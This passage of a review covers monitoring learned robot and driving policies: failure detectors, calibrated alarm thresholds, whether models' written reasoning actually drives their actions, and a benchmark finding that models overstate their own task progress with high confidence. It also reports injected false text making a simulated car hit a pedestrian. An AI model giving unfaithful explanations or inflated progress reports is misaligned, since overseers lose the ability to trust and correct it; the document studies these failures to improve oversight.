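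A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still miss many failures. When Bhardwaj and colleagues held false alarms to 5%, the progress probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run and 64% by the end. The simpler version of SAFE had caught 8% by halfway and 77% by the end, while the LSTM version had caught 37% and 72%. A developer who wants early warnings may prefer the LSTM version, even though its AUROC is lower.

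### Different results on a real arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real arm with 120 runs of six tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving an open bag of coffee. They report moment-level AUROCs of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.75 for the retrained Robometer. On unseen tasks, the probe reached 0.81, while the two versions of SAFE fell to 0.60 and 0.51. These results reversed the ranking from the simulator, where SAFE was better at identifying such moments.

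The evidence for the probe is promising but weak. Each task had only 20 runs, and the reported averages across tasks do not match the individual task scores, which have a simple average of 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for the activation version of FAIL-Detect. On the coffee bean pouring task, the probe scored 0.26 when its training data included the task and 0.84 when it did not. Including the task in training should not make a detector that much worse, so either the sample is too small or one of the numbers is wrong.

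SAFE's poor results on unseen tasks may not be typical either. In Park and colleagues' tests on a different robot arm with the same type of policy, the simpler version of SAFE reached balanced accuracies of 80% and 88% on unseen tasks. The poor results were reported with a different measure, but a detector that was close to guessing would have a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

The results may also depend on the policy. Liu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's activations and found little separation between successful and failed runs, whereas Gu and colleagues found a clear region of failure for π0-FAST. The two plots reduce the activations to two dimensions by different methods, so they are not directly comparable. However, the simpler version of SAFE also did worse on unseen tasks with OpenVLA (AUROC 0.73) than with π0-FAST (0.80). Developers should therefore test a probe on each policy instead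 of relying on results from another.

### Predicting what a proposed action will lead to

Most of these detectors assess the current situation, but the same situation can end well or badly depending on the next movement. For example, a gripper just above a cup may secure it by moving straight down or knock it over by moving sideways, and the two cases look identical until the arm moves.

ReAP, the monitor built by Liu and colleagues, assesses both the current image and the proposed movement. Developers train it in two stages:

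1. A detector learns to turn camera images into a compact description and a risk score. In training, the target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.
2. A predictor takes the current description and the policy's proposed batch of motion, and estimates the description after the robot has carried out the motion. The detector, which no longer changes, then assigns a risk score to this predicted description.

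ReAP predicts whether the task will fail and raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold. The checker built by Shan and colleagues also examines a motion in advance, but it looks for hazards such as collisions.

Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor used the proposed motion. When they replaced that motion with one from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. When they retrained the predictor with all motions set to zero, accuracy fell to 60%.

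With OpenVLA, looking ahead improved balanced accuracy modestly, from 74% for the detector alone to 76% for the predictor alone and 77% for both. The combination mainly gave earlier warnings, with the first alarm coming after 33% of a failed run on average, compared with 45% for the detector alone. FIPER was more accurate at 81%, but its first alarm came after 81% of the run on average. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end. For a robot that is about to drop something, a somewhat less accurate warning a third of the way through the run may well be more useful than a more accurate one near the end.

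On a real robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. SAFE reached 69%, 89% and 68%. The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to each decision by the policy, so it can finish before the arm moves. But it predicts only as far ahead as the proposed motion, and a mistake may take much longer to cause a failure.

### Failure data and access to the policy

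Training SAFE requires failed runs. For their real-robot tests, Gu and colleagues collected 30 failures and 30 successes for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in total. Collecting failures is feasible when a robot handles blocks and plastic cups, but less so when it handles hot oil or works with patients. Detectors trained only on successes avoid this problem, a benefit that Agia (2026) emphasises in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation that includes the work on Sentinel. The progress probe makes this option more attractive, because it needs no failed runs and still did well on unseen tasks in the simulator.

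SAFE and the progress probe also need access to activations. The company that runs the policy has them, but a hospital that buys a robot with a closed policy probably does not. If the manufacturer retrains the policy, the activations may change, and the monitor may need retraining too. A camera-based monitor has neither problem, and if it has its own cameras, it can also be a more independent check.

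In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind at Siemens. It uses only the instruction and the camera images to estimate which phase the robot is in, whether it has failed and whether the task is complete. Because labelled failures are scarce, the researchers first trained the model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, partly by having it predict how a scene would change after a given command. They then trained it on 52 or 100 labelled runs. With 52, it was worse at detecting failures than a retrained Robometer, and with 100 it was slightly better.

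RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels into a tote, and the robot recovered from 13. In 40 simulated tool-sorting trials, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either set, and each check takes about 0.2 seconds. This is the most practical result among the video methods because the alarms led to recoveries. However, zero unnecessary recoveries in 40 real trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%, and the monitor's training data included both tasks.

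### Coming failure or changed scenery

A monitor is most useful if it raises an alarm before a failure happens, but most of the evidence so far concerns failures that have already begun. In Gu and colleagues' real-robot examples, SAFE raised its alarm after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

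In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether activations contain a signal in the steps before a failure. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 100 times with normal images and 100 times with a black rectangle over part of the image. The rectangle reduced the number of successful runs from 57 to 17. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, and tested whether it gave the last 15 steps higher scores than earlier ones.

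In failed runs with the rectangle, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. Changed scenery alone cannot explain this, because the rectangle was present throughout and a probe that detected only the rectangle would have given early and late steps similar scores.

The result still does not show that the probe can predict failure. When the software detected no specific mistake, it recorded the failure at the time limit, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the late stages of a run. The training and test runs also shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, so the probe may have learned to recognise scenes in which the robot had failed before. Mahato and Ren acknowledge these possibilities and conclude only that the activations can be used in hindsight to distinguish the steps before a failure from other steps.

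When the probe was applied, without retraining, to runs with a shifted camera image, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Some of the signal therefore carries over to a different disturbance, but much of it does not. Changing the colours did not provide a further test because none of those 100 runs failed. This is odd, given that 43 of the 100 runs with normal images did.

A more convincing test would use new starting positions and include runs that succeed despite the disturbance, such as the 17 with the black rectangle. A probe that detects coming failure should give the successful runs low scores, while one that detects unfamiliar scenery would raise false alarms, as the novelty detectors did with the unfamiliar boxes.

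Even a probe that passed this test might raise too many false alarms to be useful. In runs with normal images, Mahato and Ren's best probe raised 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been correct, since many of these runs failed. But the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for individual steps, so about one step in twenty, or 15 in a run of 300, would exceed it even if nothing went wrong.

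## Deciding when to raise an alarm

Mahato and Ren chose their threshold from the scores of individual steps, but a small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up over a run. Suppose a monitor scores the household robot five times a second, and each normal step has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The 40-second trip to the cup has 200 steps, so about 18% of successful trips would trigger a false alarm. An eight-hour day would produce about 144 false alarms. In practice, neighbouring steps resemble each other, so false alarms cluster and affect fewer runs, but the rate per run is still well above the rate per step.

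### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* avoids this problem by setting the threshold from whole runs. Suppose the developer tolerates false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 99 successful runs from outside the detector's training data.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Sort the 99 peak scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the 95th as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds it.

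For N calibration runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

Suppose a new successful run is *exchangeable* with the 99 old ones, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. Its peak score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound needs no other assumption, and it holds even if the scores do not help distinguish failures from successes.

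For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 5% limit but catch only about 5% of failures. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated detectors for four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle, with 19 successful runs each. With a camera on the robot's wrist, their method caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera and the same guarantee, it raised no false alarms but caught only 46% of failures.

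The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. A developer who collects 99 unusually smooth runs gets a threshold that is too low. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 2% and 9% in nine calibrations out of ten. With 19 runs, the fewest that allow a 5% tolerance, the threshold is the highest peak. One in twenty of these calibrations gives a true rate above 14%.

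To guarantee that a monitor catches failures, developers need failed runs for calibration too, as Agia points out. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both successful and failed runs to look for thresholds that meet two targets with at least 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught by the time they begin. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated tests, depending on the target, the method returned no threshold because it found none that qualified. Where it did return one, both targets held on familiar tasks. Ordinary conformal prediction always returned a threshold, but met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of the tests. Its guarantee holds only on average, so these results don't contradict it, but an operator has just one monitor and may prefer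 to know in advance that the data are inadequate.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold works badly for scores that rise even during successful runs. The simpler version of SAFE, for example, adds up positive numbers, so its score can only rise. Suppose the score averages 2 after ten seconds of a successful run and 8 after forty. A constant threshold would have to be above 8 to avoid frequent false alarms, which makes failures hard to detect early in a run.

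*SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that varies over time, δₜ = μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the average score of successful calibration runs at time t and hₜ is a margin. With a margin of 1.5, the threshold would be 3.5 after ten seconds and 9.5 after forty. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets the margin by taking each calibration run's largest deviation from the average and, for a 5% tolerance, choosing a value that 95% of these deviations don't exceed. The guarantee again covers the whole run, but it is only approximate here because the method omits the small correction from N to N + 1.

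A threshold that changes with the time elapsed in a task depends on the robot keeping the pace of earlier runs. If a robot reaches a cup five seconds late because someone moved the cup, the monitor compares its grasp with the part of earlier runs in which the cup was already in the gripper. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because new conditions can change how fast a robot works.

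Huang and colleagues tried both types of threshold on the same scores. For their wrist-camera method, the varying threshold reduced detection from 95.6% to 87.5% and false alarms from 2.5% to zero. For a score based on the spread of planned actions, it reduced detection from 29% to 10% and raised false alarms from zero to 17.5%. A varying threshold is therefore worth testing but is not a safe default.

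### Adding up small deviations

A single high score may be noise. One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several in a row, as Ahmed, Nag and colleagues do in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). This rule misses a robot that does something slightly odd every second or so but never several times in a row.

A *cumulative-sum* alarm, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that rises with unusual behaviour and falls with normal behaviour. Gupta includes one in a toolkit for monitoring robot actions, published in May 2026. Its total at step t is

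Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 1[pₜ < α] − α),

where pₜ is roughly the share of calibration actions at least as unusual as the current one, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05, an unusual action adds 0.95 and any other action subtracts 0.05. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the alarm threshold h is 3, and each unusual action adds 0.95 to the total while each normal one subtracts 0.05. A single unusual action has no lasting effect, because 19 normal ones cancel it. Starting from zero, four unusual actions in a row bring the total to 3.8 and trigger the alarm. If every fifth action is unusual, beginning with the first, the total reaches 3.2 on step 16. However, about one action in twenty counts as unusual even when the agent is behaving normally, so additions and subtractions balance and the total drifts up and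 down. It would then cross the threshold by chance every few hundred steps. A higher h makes these false alarms rarer but delays true ones.

Gupta gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the CUSUM alarm. The paper's results concern how well various measures of a robot's motion, computed over complete simulated runs, separate failures from successes. They differ by type of policy:

| Policy | How it produces motion | Test | AUROC, reversals of direction | AUROC, jerk |
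|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Picks from a learned set of movements | Pushing a block, 100 runs | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Diffusion Policy | Gradually refines random noise | Pushing a block, 100 runs | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| ACT | Predicts batches of continuous motion | Two arms passing a cube, 50 runs | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Moving back and forth was a sign of failure for all three policies. Jerk, or abrupt changes in acceleration, was a strong sign only for VQ-BeT, whose movements jump from one stored pattern to another. Diffusion Policy's movements tended to stay smooth when it failed. ACT ran on a different task, so its results may reflect the task as much as the policy. A developer who adds up deviations should still choose a measure that suits the policy.

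*CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) measures how well CUSUM alarms work on a wheeled off-road robot. The detector is meant to detect when a person would judge it unsafe to continue, for example as the robot starts to tip on a slope. For each frame, it adds zₜ − 3 to a running total, where zₜ is how far the frame's score is above its normal level, in units similar to standard deviations. About 97% of normal frames therefore reduce the total or leave it at zero.

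At five new sites, with thresholds set to allow about ten false alarms an hour, the CUSUM alarm caught 85 of 142 hazards. An alarm that used the same scores one frame at a time caught 53. A plain sum over the last four seconds caught only 26, so CUSUM's subtraction seems as important as its addition. At three of the sites a person drove the robot, and the researchers had to reconstruct its planned path from where it later went, which may have helped the detector. At the two sites where the robot drove itself, the CUSUM alarm caught 44 of 61 hazards.

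### How many alarms are true

Ten false alarms an hour were acceptable in these tests because hazards were very common. The robot caught 85 hazards, and the published rates imply about 32 false alarms in 3.4 hours of normal driving, so almost three-quarters of all alarms were true. If the robot met one hazard an hour and caught 60% of them, there would be about 16 false alarms for every true one.

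The same arithmetic applies to runs. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of 1,000 runs, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Of the 10 failures, it catches 9. Of the 990 successes, it interrupts about 50. Only 9 of 59 alarms are true, or 15%. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of runs that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. If half of all runs failed, as in many of the test sets used to compare detectors, the same monitor would be right 95% of the time. With 1% failures, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for even half of the alarms to be true.

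Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to turn their two guarantees into a minimum share of true alarms, which was between 58% and 71% in their tests. That minimum depends on how often the robot fails. Their strictest target allowed false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. At that target, the guaranteed minimum for a robot that fails 1% of the time would be only about 9%, even if the monitor caught every failure. As a policy improves and fails less often, a smaller share of alarms will therefore be true unless the monitor improves too.

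### Early or certain

Evidence of failure usually builds up during a run, so earlier alarms are less certain. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, with false alarms held to 5%, the progress probe had detected no failures a quarter of the way through the run, and the LSTM version of SAFE had detected 11%. Some failures had probably not begun by then, so the fraction of the run elapsed is a poor measure of delay.

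Measuring the delay from the moment things go wrong is more useful. The wrist-camera detector built by Huang and colleagues had an average delay of 0.98 seconds. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera but 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The CUSUM alarm tested by Kang and Seo had a median delay of 3.7 seconds, although 64 of its 85 correct alarms came more than two seconds before the person took over.

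Studies can reach different conclusions depending on what they count as an early alarm. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that its detector raises alarms before a failure is visible, while SAFE detects failures only once they occur. Podolinsky and colleagues instead counted failures caught at or before a labelled starting time. By this measure, the LSTM version of SAFE beat ActProbe on unseen tasks in all five simulated comparisons. An AI model labelled these starting times from the videos, so they are probably imprecise.

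Early detection on a real robot is still weak. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught in time over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On unseen real-robot tasks, their detector averaged 26%, while flagging runs at random from the first step would average 20%.

A single AUROC doesn't show most of this. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that would interrupt most successful runs. It is usually computed from each run's peak score, so an alarm in the last second counts as much as one in the first. It also doesn't depend on how often the robot fails. Ahmed and colleagues compared two detectors with AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988, and the first raised half as many false alarms as the second. An operator should ask for the detection rate, the delay and the number of false alarms per day at the threshold the monitor will use.

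### When new runs differ from the old ones

All these guarantees weaken under distribution shift. Likely causes include hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment or in how people operate the robot (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). In the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, ordinary conformal prediction met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of cases on unseen tasks. Their joint method met it in 40% to 86% of the cases where it returned a threshold, but those were presumably the easier ones.

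*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, August 2026) tested a practical remedy. The researchers altered tasks without changing the goal, for instance by adding a toy to the table or rewording "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They then reran the policy on the altered tasks and used these runs to train SAFE's detector, calibrate its varying threshold, or both. The test runs included clutter, new lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions.

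The table shows F1 scores, averaged over nine tolerance settings from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of failures caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, without altered runs | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
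| Altered runs in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered runs in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real arm, SAFE without altered runs scored lower than an alarm that sounds on every run. Altered runs improved the score, more when used in training than in calibration. With π0, even the best version scored well below the constant alarm. The constant alarm scored high because more than half of the test runs failed. It would be useless in practice, but a working detector should score higher.

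Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm when they used altered runs in both stages. These values aren't comparable with AUROCs from other papers, because they measure the area under only the part of the curve that the nine settings reach, while a full AUROC covers every threshold. An alarm that always sounds scores 0 here instead of 0.5, so 0.38 does not mean worse than guessing. A method can also gain area by raising more false alarms at its loosest setting, because that extends the curve. The F1 scores are therefore better evidence of the improvement.

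The method still needs much improvement on the real arm, especially at strict settings. At a 10% tolerance, the F1 score for π0 was 0.17 without altered runs, 0.30 with them in both stages and 0.45 with them in training only. Adding more kinds of alteration, such as coloured tabletops and passive sentences, generally did not improve F1 in simulation. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes that the altered runs do not cover.

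The alternative is to recalibrate where the robot works, and again as conditions change. Recalibrating at a 5% tolerance takes at least 19 new successful runs. Someone also has to check that those runs succeeded, because a silent failure among them could raise the threshold enough that the next failure goes undetected.

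## What the agent says about its own reasoning and progress

Some agents write down what is in front of them, why they are about to move and how much of the task is finished. A supervisor can read such text without training a detector or interpreting a table of joint angles. But the text helps only if it matches the process that moves the robot or the actual state of the task.

### Policies that write before they move

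A policy with *embodied chain of thought* writes a short statement of reasoning and uses it as an input when computing the motion. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy of this kind, in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. When asked to turn on a stove, it described where the stove was, named the knob as the part to move and ended with an instruction to turn it. It then output ten small movements, took in new images and wrote a new statement. Some driving models write a scene description, a reason and a manoeuvre, for example that a cyclist is ahead, the car has to leave room and it should slow down.

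Developers hoped that people could use this text to catch a wrong intention and correct it. Trinh and colleagues recount an early test in which success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when researchers rewrote a policy's text based on human feedback.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

Written reasoning can improve a policy's performance without showing how the policy chooses its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose a driving model writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, but it is reacting to the brake lights of the car in front. A supervisor who relies on the text will expect the model to brake for the next pedestrian even when there is no car in front, and it may not.

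The Stanford-led team first checked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo on 200 samples. One was trained only on annotated examples, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The second version's sideways positioning improved most reliably where its text was also better. But its paths often improved even when neither text matched the scene or when the first version's text was better. The evidence for a link is inconclusive because the 200 samples were spread over so many categories.

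Other evidence suggests that a model can explain a driving scene well without driving well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models on questions about causes, such as whether a car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and a model's accuracy on these questions had no statistical relationship to the accuracy of its paths. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), GPT-4o correctly wrote that the car was in a lane going straight, but its predicted path followed false text in the prompt.

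### Changing the text to see whether the motion changes

Agreement between text and motion cannot establish faithfulness, because both may follow from the same picture. Foutter and colleagues therefore define it by intervention. Let o be the observation, z₁ the scene description, z₂ the reason, z₃ the manoeuvre and a the motion. If a researcher overwrites the manoeuvre with z₃′, a faithful policy satisfies

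p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′),

where "do" marks a value that the researcher sets. If the new manoeuvre is "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera image must not bring back the original plan to stay in lane. Similarly, a change to the scene description or the reason has to carry through to everything after it. The definition is very strict, since a real car also needs the image to determine how sharply to turn.

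Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran interventions of this kind on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They replaced the stated decision with a contradictory one and measured how far the path moved on average. Because any rewording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, the contradictory decision moved the path 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 m, so the text had about 19% of the effect of the images.

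*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text in a driving simulator and also measured how often text and motion agreed. The table combines results from both studies.

| Model | How well text and motion agree | What happens when the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes | Deleting the text matters more than changing its meaning |
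| ORION | Speed matched the text 74–100% of the time | Shuffled words have the same effect as the original |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes | Text about a car ahead makes it brake; it covers 20 m less in six seconds |

How closely an agent's text matches its motion is a poor guide to how much the text influences that motion. ORION's text matched its speed best. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that had preceded braking, ORION's predicted path shortened by 0.44 m on average. The same words in shuffled order shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. The text affected the motion, but evidently not through its meaning.

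Alpamayo-1.5's low agreement may partly reflect how it was measured. Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended, so a car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane could count as a mismatch. Even so, a supervisor who reads "nudge left" learns almost nothing about which side the car will end up on.

A policy that met the strict definition of faithfulness would follow every mistake in its own text, which could be dangerous. In a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and made Alpamayo-1.5's text state that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model wrote its own text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. The simulator's images differed from the model's training data, which probably made the text more influential than it would be on a real road.

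### Five checks on one explanation

Interventions are impractical as a training signal, so Foutter and colleagues derived five checks that a faithful explanation has to pass:

- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The reason follows from the scene description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the reason.
- The motion carries out the manoeuvre.
- The motion also fits the reason.

The last check detects cases where a car's stated reason is a nearby cyclist and its chosen manoeuvre is "slow down", but the car slows too little to avoid hitting the cyclist.

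The researchers trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, to perform the checks, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on 250 labelled examples. They then used its scores, along with the accuracy of the path, as a reward in reinforcement learning. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% when the reward was path accuracy alone and 57.5% when it came from a general AI judge. The path error was about 4% larger than with path accuracy alone. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini 3.1 Pro passes, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test.

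There is little evidence that these explanations help in rare situations. The team edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both text and motion in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5.

The five checks can help a monitor find false explanations, but passing all of them does not prove that an explanation is faithful. A policy could compute its motion directly from the image and separately generate an accurate account of the same scene. It would pass every check, even though replacing the text would not change the motion.

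### Correct text, unchanged motion

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the text as the policy writes it and predicts whether the finished text will be correct. If the text seems likely to be wrong, the monitor steers the next words towards more promising ones. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, labelled the texts as correct or incorrect, and the monitor's predictions matched those labels 88.9% of the time for Alpamayo-1.5 and 85.4% for DeepThinkVLA.

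The corrections reduced the driving model's collisions from 46 to 32 on 300 difficult simulated clips. Over all 888 clips, the reduction was too small to be statistically significant. Each decision took about 2.3 seconds, which is far too slow for traffic.

For the robot arm, the corrections raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69% to 90%, but task success stayed at about 78%. When the policy's own text announced a grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in the next batch of motion only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and did not noticeably move in the rest. Some of the stationary cases may be harmless, because the text can announce a grasp while the arm is still approaching, but the opposite movements are less likely to be. When the text announced a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often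 as it opened.

Trinh and colleagues found that text could strongly affect the same policy. Instructions that named the wrong object cut its success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%. Inserting the text the policy would have written for the correct instruction raised the rate to 59.3%. In these tasks, several goals were possible in the same scene, and only the inserted text named the right one. The two results are compatible if the policy relies on its text mainly when the instruction and the picture don't determine what to do. A supervisor therefore can't assume that text that once steered the robot will do so in an ordinary run.

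### Comparing the plan with its predicted outcome

A monitor can also use the text as a standard for the motion, without assuming that the text produced it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, did this with a robot-arm policy that writes all the steps of its task, the steps it has finished and the step it needs to do next. Suppose the next step is to pick up the soup, but the policy's motion would grasp the cream cheese. The method, SEAL, works in three stages:

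1. The policy proposes ten different sequences of motion for the same step.
2. A simulator predicts how each would end.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it did up to 15 percentage points better than the alternatives. With a changed camera angle and background, it succeeded in only 45% of runs, but this was over 17 points better than the next-best method.

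These results depend on unusually good predictions, because Wu and colleagues ran the candidates in copies of the same simulator used for the test. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which can be wrong about a slippery cup. The check also fails if none of the ten candidates works or if GPT-4o misjudges a detail of the grip. SEAL also doesn't check whether the plan matches the request, so if the policy misread the request and wrote "pick up the cream cheese", SEAL would help it carry out that plan.

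### Reasoning without words

Some developers are moving away from reasoning in text. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for control, because a sentence such as "pick up the cup" covers many batches of motion and does little to help choose the next one. Before it moves, their policy computes a set of vectors (lists of numbers), which it uses for all the batches it then plans and never turns into words. On two real robots, average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with the policy π0.5.

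This reasoning is called "verifiable" in the sense that, during training, a second copy of the model has to predict good actions from the same vectors. This is evidence that the vectors contain useful information, but it doesn't help a person work out what that information is.

A policy can also learn from written reasoning and then produce none when it runs. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses written reasoning to shape the network during training, then removes the reasoning component, so the working robot writes nothing. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise concludes that reasoning helps when it shapes what the policy learns, and that longer or more explicit text is not better in itself.

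*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moves the model's written explanation from before the decision to after it. When the model wrote first and acted second, deliberately wrong text cut its F1 score for navigation from 72% to 12%. Models trained to decide first and explain afterwards performed better in both driving and robot-arm tasks, and errors in the text could no longer affect the action. But a monitor can't use an explanation written after the decision to stop the action, and correcting the explanation doesn't change the decision.

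If a policy produces no text, a monitor can still use probes on its activations, but each probe estimates something that developers chose in advance, such as progress or risk. A reader of text can notice a danger that nobody had listed, such as the chlorine in Alt's test. Trinh and colleagues point out that text is also the only one of these forms that a person can rewrite. Wordless reasoning does improve performance, so the loss of readable text is likely to become more common.

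### Eight models report their own progress

A supervisor can check an agent's progress report against the state of the room, so the report can be useful even if it reveals nothing about how the agent chose its actions. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such reports from eight current models, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices: 15 simple bodily actions, 25 navigation tasks, 25 tasks with one object and 35 with several goals. The simulated body could walk, carry and clean, and unlike a robot, it could also eat and get hungry.

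In each round, the model received a camera image, a written list of visible objects, the state of its body and a history of its actions. Before acting, it reported which goals it had met, whether the last step had brought progress, no change or a setback, and which goals it expected to meet in the end. It also forecast the outcome before the run and reviewed it afterwards. Every report came with a confidence between 0 and 100%. The simulator supplied the true answers, which the model never received.

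The researchers added 17 kinds of hidden disturbance, such as a held object falling, a door not responding, or the lights coming back on. These events produced no error message, but their effects usually appeared in the next image and list. Of the 800 runs, 49.1% had no disturbance.

Late in a run, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Early reports were more accurate, probably because "nothing done yet" is usually right at the start. Later, a model has to check whether each new action worked and whether everything it achieved earlier still holds. By contrast, forecasts of the final outcome started close to complete success and came down as the run went on, but even reviews after the run were generally too optimistic.

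The models' confidence did not fall enough to reflect their errors. Seven models became less confident about their progress late in the run, but their accuracy fell further. Gemini's average confidence stayed between 96% and 97% throughout. A common measure of this problem is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of reports sorted by confidence, with larger groups counting more. If a model is 95% confident in each of 80 reports and 75% of them are right, and 65% confident in each of 20 others and 60% of them are right, the error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 percentage points. For the reviews after the run, the eight models' calibration errors ranged from 9 to 35 points.

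### The bread on the floor

The models recognised real progress fairly well. When they misjudged a single step, they usually either reported progress when nothing relevant had changed or missed a setback. Many false reports of progress involved the wrong object. For example, one model that had to eat bread ate an aubergine instead and reported progress with 96% confidence.

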